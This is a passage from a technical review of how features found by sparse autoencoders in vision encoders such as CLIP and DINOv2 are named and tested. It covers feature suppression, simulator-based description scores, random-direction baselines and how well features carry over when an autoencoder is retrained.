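These changes are more informative than a fall in accuracy would be, because with 200 species available, a general disturbance would rarely change the prediction to a similar-looking bird that lacks the one suppressed trait. But these are four chosen examples, and they don't show how many Blue Jay photographs would change in the same way.

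The new answers also fit other names. Suppose the "blue feathers" feature really stood for the Blue Jay as a species. Suppressing it would remove support for "Blue Jay", and the classifier would move to its second choice, which might well be the nutcracker. Testing the same feature on other photographs would separate the possibilities:

| Name | Indigo Bunting (a small blue bird) | Blue car |
|---|---|---|
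| Blue feathers | Fires, and suppressing it moves the answer to a bird that isn't blue | Does not fire |
| Blue Jay | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Blue | Fires, with the same effect | Fires |

A second set of experiments used DINOv2, an image-only encoder, with a simple classifier that assigns one of ADE20K's classes to each patch. Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach photograph. The classifier then labeled the sandy area "earth, ground" and "water", while its labels for the rest of the picture stayed much the same. Suppressing a "painting" feature removed a framed painting from the output, and suppressing a "toilet" feature removed a toilet. When they suppressed a "bed" feature, the classifier labeled the pillows "pillow" and the bedspread "table".

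Stevens and colleagues take the lack of change elsewhere as a sign that the features work independently. The strength of this evidence depends on how the feature is suppressed. Setting it to zero doesn't directly change patches where it wasn't firing, because zⱼ is already zero there. Only the last layer's attention could carry a change to them. Pushing the feature below zero changes every patch, so the stability of the sky or the sea is then stronger evidence. The interface that Stevens and colleagues built allows changes in either direction, so anyone reporting such a test should give the value they used.

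In one street scene, suppressing a "car" feature removed the cars and a van from the output. Here the effect helps name the feature, because it suggests that the feature covers more kinds of vehicle than "car" implies. A heatmap would probably have suggested this too, by highlighting the van.

### Masking features by class

Lim and colleagues tested PatchSAE's features in groups. They replaced the output of layer 11 in CLIP ViT-B/16 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, kept some features, set the others to zero, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet:

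| What the last layer receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original vectors | 68.25% |
| A reconstruction from all the features | 64.82% |
| A reconstruction from none of them | 0.1% |

The loss of 3.4 points in the second row comes from imperfect reconstruction, so the features together retain most of the information CLIP uses for this task. The result in the last row is almost inevitable. With every feature set to zero, all images give the same vectors, and accuracy falls to chance, which is 0.1 per cent for 1,000 classes. The same would happen with any set of features, including random ones with no meaning.

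For each class, Lim and colleagues found the features that fired on the most patches of its training images. Turning off even a few of these features reduced accuracy sharply, while keeping only these preserved much of it. Turning off the same number of random features, or of features common to the whole dataset, made little difference until the number was large. The model's ability to tell classes apart is therefore concentrated in features typical of each class.

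Keeping only the features typical of hens when testing hen photographs gives the model information about the correct class, because that class determines which features stay on. Turning features off is the fairer test. It still doesn't show whether any feature's name is accurate, because Lim and colleagues picked the features by how often they fired, and some that matter for "hen" could respond to straw.

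The same work shows that a feature can keep firing on the same images while its influence on the answer changes, because that influence depends on the rest of the model. Lim and colleagues compared CLIP with MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a new task by adding a few learned vectors to its inputs. MaPLe raised accuracy from 56 to 88 per cent on half the classes in a collection of flower photographs, yet almost the same features were active. On average, about 11 features per class were highly active in both models, and only about one class in a hundred had a feature that switched between high and low activity. They conclude that adaptation mostly changes how the model connects existing features to classes.

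### Finding the features behind a wrong answer

Some of the same researchers later built a tool for VLMs that answer questions in text. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VisualScratchpad*, attach an autoencoder with 32,768 features to the CLIP ViT-L encoder and connect its features to the words of the answer. A single image activates many features that have nothing to do with the question, so the tool weights each feature by the attention that a word pays to each patch:

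score = Σₚ (attention from the word to patch p × the feature's activation on patch p)

Suppose a lawn feature fires at 2 on 50 patches and a walking-frame feature fires at 5 on 4 patches. Their activations add up to 100 and 20 over the image, so the lawn feature ranks first. If 10 per cent of the word's attention is on the lawn and 40 per cent is on the walking frame, spread evenly over the patches of each, then weighting the activations by attention gives the lawn feature a score of 0.2 and the walking-frame feature a score of 2.0.

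These weights are averages over all the layers and heads of the language model, so they are only a rough guide to what the answer depends on. They are also affected by long vectors. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a similar model, Jiang and colleagues found that background patches with long vectors drew the language model's attention when it answered a question. VisualScratchpad could therefore rank features from an empty wall too highly. It filters out the features that fire most often or most strongly, which may remove some of these background features.

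In one example, researchers asked LLaVA-Next-8B whether an elderly person was sitting or standing. The person was standing with a walking frame, but the model answered "sitting". The model attended to the frame, and the features active there included ones the researchers named "(wheel)chair" and "sitting". Setting these features to zero changed the answer to "standing".

Removing the idea of sitting took two rounds, because related features still represented it after the first and the researchers had to find and remove those too. Lim and colleagues warn that a concept can come back through connected features, so they group features that are active for the same words. When the model described an underwater scene, the groups corresponded to four topics in the description, and removing one group deleted its topic but left the others.

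The explanation of the mistake in the walking-frame case is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the birds. There were only two possible answers, so any disturbance that weakened "sitting" enough would have produced the right one. One useful control would be to remove other features with similar activations from the same patches, which should leave the answer unchanged if the explanation is right. Another would be to remove the same features when the person really is sitting in a wheelchair. If the model then answers "standing", the features carry evidence of sitting, and removing them permanently would cause new mistakes.

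The names given to features are also uncertain. A feature that fires on a walking frame may represent mobility aids in general rather than wheelchairs, and the language model may associate mobility aids with sitting. Removing the feature would correct the answer in either case, so the correction doesn't show which name is right.

A feature can have a suitable name even if it has little influence on a particular answer. In another example, the model was asked whether a cup was on a surface or a hand. It answered "on a surface", although it attended to the hand and features for gloves were active there. It answered correctly when the researchers asked about "a hand with a mitten". They suggest that the model doesn't connect gloves closely enough with the word "hand", though the new wording also hints at the answer.

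A third example used an optical illusion that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. The model described a duck, though rabbit features were also active. When the researchers suppressed the duck features and strengthened the rabbit features, the model described a rabbit instead. This shows that the features can steer the output. Because both groups were changed at once, it doesn't show which change was needed, or whether the rabbit features had any influence at their normal strength.

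### Why an effect does not prove the name

A feature's effect on the output is roughly its activation multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that activation, as in Dreyer and colleagues' contribution score. This effect is the same whether or not the feature is named correctly.

Suppose a feature responds to straw but someone has named it "hen". The classifier has learned that straw makes "hen" more likely. On 100 photographs of hens, it gives the right answer for 90, and after someone suppresses the feature, for only 50. This looks like strong support for the name until one sorts the photographs:

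| Photographs of hens | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 80 with straw | 74 | 34 |
| 20 without straw | 16 | 16 |

The feature doesn't fire on images of hens without straw, so suppressing it there has no effect. If it were really a hen feature, suppressing it should have an effect whether or not the image contains straw. Counting how often the feature fires in each group of images would have shown that it was misnamed, without any suppression.

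Register neurons are an even clearer case, because they have a large effect but do not represent a concept. They determine where the model puts its long vectors, whatever the image shows. When Jiang and colleagues set them to zero in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 without moving the long vectors elsewhere, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20 per cent. Someone who saw the neurons fire on patches of sky and wall might wrongly conclude that CLIP relies heavily on a feature for plain backgrounds.

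## Predicting a feature's firing from its description

Suppressing a feature measures its effect on the output, which doesn't depend on how people describe the feature. Predicting the feature's activations from its description tests the description more strictly and requires only activation data. Someone receives the description "hen" and some photographs that weren't used to write it, then predicts where the feature fires and how strongly. A program compares these predictions with the true activations.

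If a feature described as "hen" responds to straw, the predictions will be too high for hens on grass and too low for empty barns with straw on the floor. If it responds only to white hens, the predictions will be too high for brown ones. A single test can therefore catch errors of location, coverage and selectivity. It can't establish what causes the feature to fire, because "hen" will still predict a straw feature well if the new photographs also show hens on straw.

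### An explainer and a simulator

With thousands of features to test, language models have to stand in for people. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a method from research on text, where a language model can read each word beside its activation. Image patches have no words, so the adapted method uses captions. It has six steps for each feature:

1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA 1.5 describe the texture, shapes and colours in each of the 16 cells.
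2. Average the feature's activations over the patches in each cell, and rescale the results to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
3. Find the ten images with the highest average activation.
4. Give the captions and activations of five of these images to a language model, the explainer, which writes a one-sentence description.
5. Give the description to a second language model, the simulator, with the captions of the other five images and of five random ones. The simulator predicts an activation for each cell.
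6. Calculate the correlation between the 160 predictions and the 160 true values.

With pᵢ for the prediction in cell i, tᵢ for the true value, and p̄ and t̄ for their averages, the correlation is:

score = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

Perfect predictions score 1 and useless ones score about 0. Chiaburu and colleagues used one model from Google's Gemma family as both explainer and simulator.

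One DINOv2 feature on the CUB bird photographs, described as responding mainly to green vegetation, scored 0.76. But among the cells shown to the explainer, one of cloudy sky had an activation of 6, the same as a leaf and higher than some grass, while cells of feathers had 3. Sky and leaves are both background in a picture of a bird, so "background" might have predicted the feature's activations just as well.

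The simulator also predicted 9, 8, 4 and 9 for four cells whose true values were 5, 5, 4 and 5. Correlation does not fall when all the predictions are too high by the same factor, so the score measures only relative strength.

A description can also earn a moderate score without helping to predict where in an image the feature fires. Suppose a feature fires at 8 on four cells in each of the five strong images and nowhere else. A simulator that can identify the strong images but can't distinguish their cells might predict 5 for all 80 of their cells and 0 for the other 80, which would score 0.38.

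### Scores with real and shuffled captions

For a ReLU autoencoder on DINOv2, the average score over 100 features was 0.35 on the bird photographs. It fell to −0.01 when Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, so the simulator was using information in the captions about the images. But the shuffling broke the link between captions and whole images as well as the link between captions and cells, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.35 came from predicting location. Shuffling captions only within each image would isolate that part.

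Scores rose with the size of the language model up to 4 billion parameters and then changed little. The smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, scored 0.20, and versions with 4, 12 and 26 billion parameters from the same generation scored 0.33, 0.35 and 0.33.

In the full comparison of three types of autoencoder, three encoders and three image collections, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Scores for SigLIP, the only one of the three encoders trained with text, ranged from 0.06 to 0.35. Each average covers about 200 features. The researchers discarded features that fired on few cells and kept those with the highest average activation, which favours features that cover large areas, such as water or foliage. A feature for a written word would rarely qualify, so the averages are weak evidence about a typical feature.

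### Two features judged by people

To find out whether the automatic score agrees with human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues gave people the same two tasks with the images themselves. Participants described what a feature responds to and then predicted its activations on a scale from 0 to 2. Twenty-one people took part initially, and the results cover 16. The study used only two features, both from an autoencoder based on matching pursuit:

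| Feature | Language model's score | People's average score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 (0.15) |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 (0.31) |

The researchers also compared the scores image by image. They excluded six of the 20 images because the feature did not fire anywhere in them, which leaves the correlation undefined. Over the other 14, the language model's scores and the people's scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The model correctly predicted no firing in four of the six excluded images, and 7 of the 16 people were right about all or nearly all six. Those seven people had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

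The interval is compatible with anything from a very weak relationship to a strong one. Water was also easier than branches for both the model and the people, and this difference alone could produce some of the correlation. A study with 50 features and a few images of each would be more informative than one with two features and many images of each, especially if the 50 included features that are hard to put into words.

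### Whether the captions are to blame

A low score for a vision autoencoder's feature may result from the captioner. Chiaburu and colleagues accept that captions lose visual detail and that errors by the captioner, explainer and simulator accumulate, so they don't attribute a low score to the feature alone. The most common words in the explanations were generic.

Some of the loss occurs before anyone reads a caption. DINOv2 divides an image into 16 × 16 patches, and each cell covers 16 patches. If a feature fires at 9.0 on one patch in a cell and at zero on the rest, the cell averages 0.56, which is lower than the average for a cell where the feature fires at 1.0 on every patch. A feature that fires strongly on eyes could therefore appear to respond most to whatever produces weak, widespread firing. The captioner also receives each cell alone, so it may describe a hen's foot as "a thin orange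 shape".

The shuffling test shows that the captions carry information but doesn't measure what they omit, so it can't settle whether captions limit prediction. In the user study, people who saw the images predicted less well than the model did from captions. This is weak evidence that captions weren't the main limitation for branches and water, though both are easy to caption.

Comparisons between autoencoders are safer than absolute scores. On the bird photographs encoded with ViT, the TopK autoencoder scored 0.02 and the matching-pursuit autoencoder scored 0.28, with the same captioner used for both. Poor captions can explain that gap only if they suit one autoencoder's features much better than the other's.

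One could also measure the highest score the method allows by replacing the feature's activations with human-drawn outlines of hens and using "hen" as the description. If this perfectly labelled artificial feature scored only 0.5, a score of 0.35 for a real feature would be respectable. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest another option, which is to have a VLM predict the activations directly from the images.

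### Scores that rank autoencoders differently

Chiaburu and colleagues' main finding is that seven scores meant to measure the quality of an autoencoder show little agreement. The seven include the description score and the Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar a feature's images are to one another. Of the 21 possible pairs, only three had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and two of those ran opposite to what sparse autoencoder theory predicts. None of the three involved the description score or the Monosemanticity Score.

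Averaging the published results over the nine combinations of encoder and image collection shows how much the ranking depends on the score:

| Autoencoder | Share of features firing per patch | Variance explained | Monosemanticity Score | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

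Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description will predict firing, since all three autoencoders reconstruct well. The disagreement between the last two columns is harder to interpret. To compute the Monosemanticity Score, Chiaburu and colleagues divided by the number of image pairs rather than their total weight, which pushes the scores of rarely firing features towards zero. In all nine combinations, the score falls as the share of firing features falls, as one would expect if it mostly measured how often features fire.

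Another of the seven scores is the share of feature pairs that ever fire on the same image. It is 1 for 23 of the 27 autoencoders, so it varies too little to correlate with much. Two of the three types of autoencoder are also unusually dense, meaning that many of their features fire at once. Half of the 12,288 features fire on each patch in the ReLU version, compared with 0.3 per cent in PatchSAE.

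The correlations compare averages for whole autoencoders, so they don't show whether descriptions best predict the individual features with high Monosemanticity Scores, which someone choosing a feature to name would want to know. The study is good evidence that one score can't replace another when comparing autoencoders, but weaker evidence that the scores measure unrelated things.

### Choosing on some images and testing on others

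Predicting a feature's firing on new images is also a useful test when the feature's label comes from a dataset instead of an explainer, because the best match among thousands of features may have scored well by chance.

In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) chose features on one set of images, the discovery set, and tested them on another. Zhou studied why VLMs wrongly report that construction workers are in danger from excavators. Zhou pasted the same worker into the same scene twice, once near the excavator and once far away, and kept 355 pairs after checking them by eye. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hazard" for 85 per cent of the near images and 76 per cent of the far ones, but for only 11 per cent of the same scenes without a worker.

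This pattern could mean that the model doesn't register distance, or that it registers distance but gives it little weight. To look for the information inside the model, Zhou trained TopK autoencoders at five points, with 32 features firing at a time. Linear probes, which can use the whole activation vector, provided a comparison. The scores are AUROCs, where AUROC is the chance that a random image from one group scores higher than a random image from the other, so guessing gives 0.5:

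| What the activation should reveal | Best single feature, held-out AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a worker is present | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Whether an excavator is present | 0.826 | 0.999 |
| Whether the worker is near or far | 0.548 | 0.824 |

The model's activations distinguish near from far, but the best single feature hardly does better than guessing. Zhou concludes that the relation is spread over many features. That is plausible, but the autoencoders left about 16 to 20 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the relation could be in that part. Training a probe on all the features together would distinguish the two explanations. A larger dictionary might also contain a feature for the relation that this one lacks.

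The result matters for names that describe how objects are arranged. The images that activate a feature most strongly might all show a worker beside an excavator, with both lit up in the heatmap. The name "worker close to an excavator" would then predict the feature's firing well on random photographs, because most of them contain neither. Testing whether "close" belongs in the name would require photographs that contain both at different distances.

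A name that passes on held-out images from the same collection may still fail on images of a different kind. Zhou's probe for distance scored 0.824 on held-out pairs, but all of them showed one upright worker pasted into a scene. On 140 unedited photographs with workers and excavators, some crowded or partly hidden, its AUROC was 0.521.

### Features with random directions

Even a high score on new images needs a baseline, because features that nobody would call discoveries might score almost as well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three such baselines by restricting what an autoencoder can learn:

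- In the frozen decoder, each feature's direction stays at its random starting value.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each feature fires stay random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments use two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, so their figures don't transfer directly to image encoders. For each autoencoder, a language model described 200 sampled features, using up to 15 of the texts that activated each feature most strongly. A second copy of the model then received the description and 100 other texts, and predicted which of them activated the feature. Half of them did, at various strengths, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The predictions were right 90 per cent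 of the time for an ordinary autoencoder and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen version.

This comparison is less damaging than it first looks, mainly because a description predicts when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and both baselines with restricted decoders have encoders that learn freely. The soft-frozen autoencoder's decoder can also learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start.

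The frozen encoder is the closest thing to a random baseline for labels. Only about 30 per cent of its features had descriptions that were right more than 70 per cent of the time, so the test can distinguish learned firing from random firing. But 30 per cent is still high, evidently because random directions pick out some texts with enough in common for a language model to describe. An accuracy of 75 per cent for a single feature is therefore not strong evidence that the feature reflects anything learned in training.

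Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial vectors made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the known features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. The team presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than a case for abandoning them.

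Results from Chiaburu and colleagues hint that random directions matter in vision too. In their ReLU autoencoders on ViT and SigLIP, the largest cosine between any two decoder directions is 0.2111 for all three image collections. Autoencoders trained on such different vectors are unlikely to match to four decimal places by coincidence, and 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a largest cosine of about 0.2. Training may have barely changed the directions from their initial values. If so, autoencoders with nearly random directions achieved description scores of 0.15 to 0.35.

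### A label after retraining

Random numbers also affect ordinary autoencoders, because training starts from random weights. Two autoencoders trained on the same vectors from different random seeds learn different features. A researcher who names feature 4,000 "hen" in one autoencoder can't expect feature 4,000 in the other to mean the same thing, and may not find a close match anywhere in it.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how often a match behaves like the original. Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings and paired features across them so that their directions agreed as closely as possible. Li then removed a feature and, separately, its match, and compared how each removal changed the encoder's output on held-out images. If δ is the change from removing the original and δ′ the change from removing its match, summed over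 all images, the error is:

output error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A match whose removal has an effect in the same direction but half as large only just passes. Each setting had 2,560 pairs:

| Setting | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that passed | Sampled features that passed with all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
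| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

The passes are convincing because none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed either when the second autoencoder had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. One feature splitting into several probably doesn't explain the low pass rates, because replacing the match with a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's features raised the number of passes only slightly, from 304 to 345 in the first setting.

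Matches often fail because two features can have similar directions but fire on different patches. Li calculates how much a pair differs at the layer where the autoencoder is attached:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths, and ρ measures how closely their activations agree from patch to patch. If two equally strong features have a c of 0.95 and a ρ of 0.95, the error is 0.20 and the features are nearly interchangeable. If ρ is instead 0.6, the error is 0.86, and a name based on one feature's heatmaps could easily be wrong for the other. An error limit of 0.25 correctly predicted the outcome of the removal test for about 99 per cent of pairs.

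Li also used COCO's outlined objects to try to check whether features' names still apply after retraining. A feature received a name if one category covered at least half of its total activation, and kept it if this held on a second set of images. Only 3, 11 and 50 of the 640 sampled features in the three settings kept a name, too few to answer the question. When both features in a pair had names, the names nearly always agreed. This included 29 of the 30 such pairs that had failed the removal test. A broad name, such as an object category, may therefore still apply after retraining even if the feature's exact effect changes.

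The pass rates may depend on the training data. Each autoencoder was trained on only 4,000 images, and more images might give more stable features. When Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained SigLIP 2 autoencoders, the strongest features were much more stable than the rest.

A feature's label can be accurate even if the feature has no match after retraining. The feature may fire on hens in every test, while the other autoencoder divides the same information into white hens and brown hens. Both sets of labels would then be accurate. The missing match instead weakens the claim that the encoder itself has a feature for hens, as opposed to one autoencoder having found a way to isolate them. Labels should therefore identify the exact autoencoder they describe, and nobody should copy them to a retrained version without checking.

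Description-based prediction could check that without COCO's categories. A simulator would receive the description written for a feature in one autoencoder and predict the activations of the matching feature in another. If the predictions were as accurate for the match as for the original, and much worse for randomly chosen features, the description would fit the match too.
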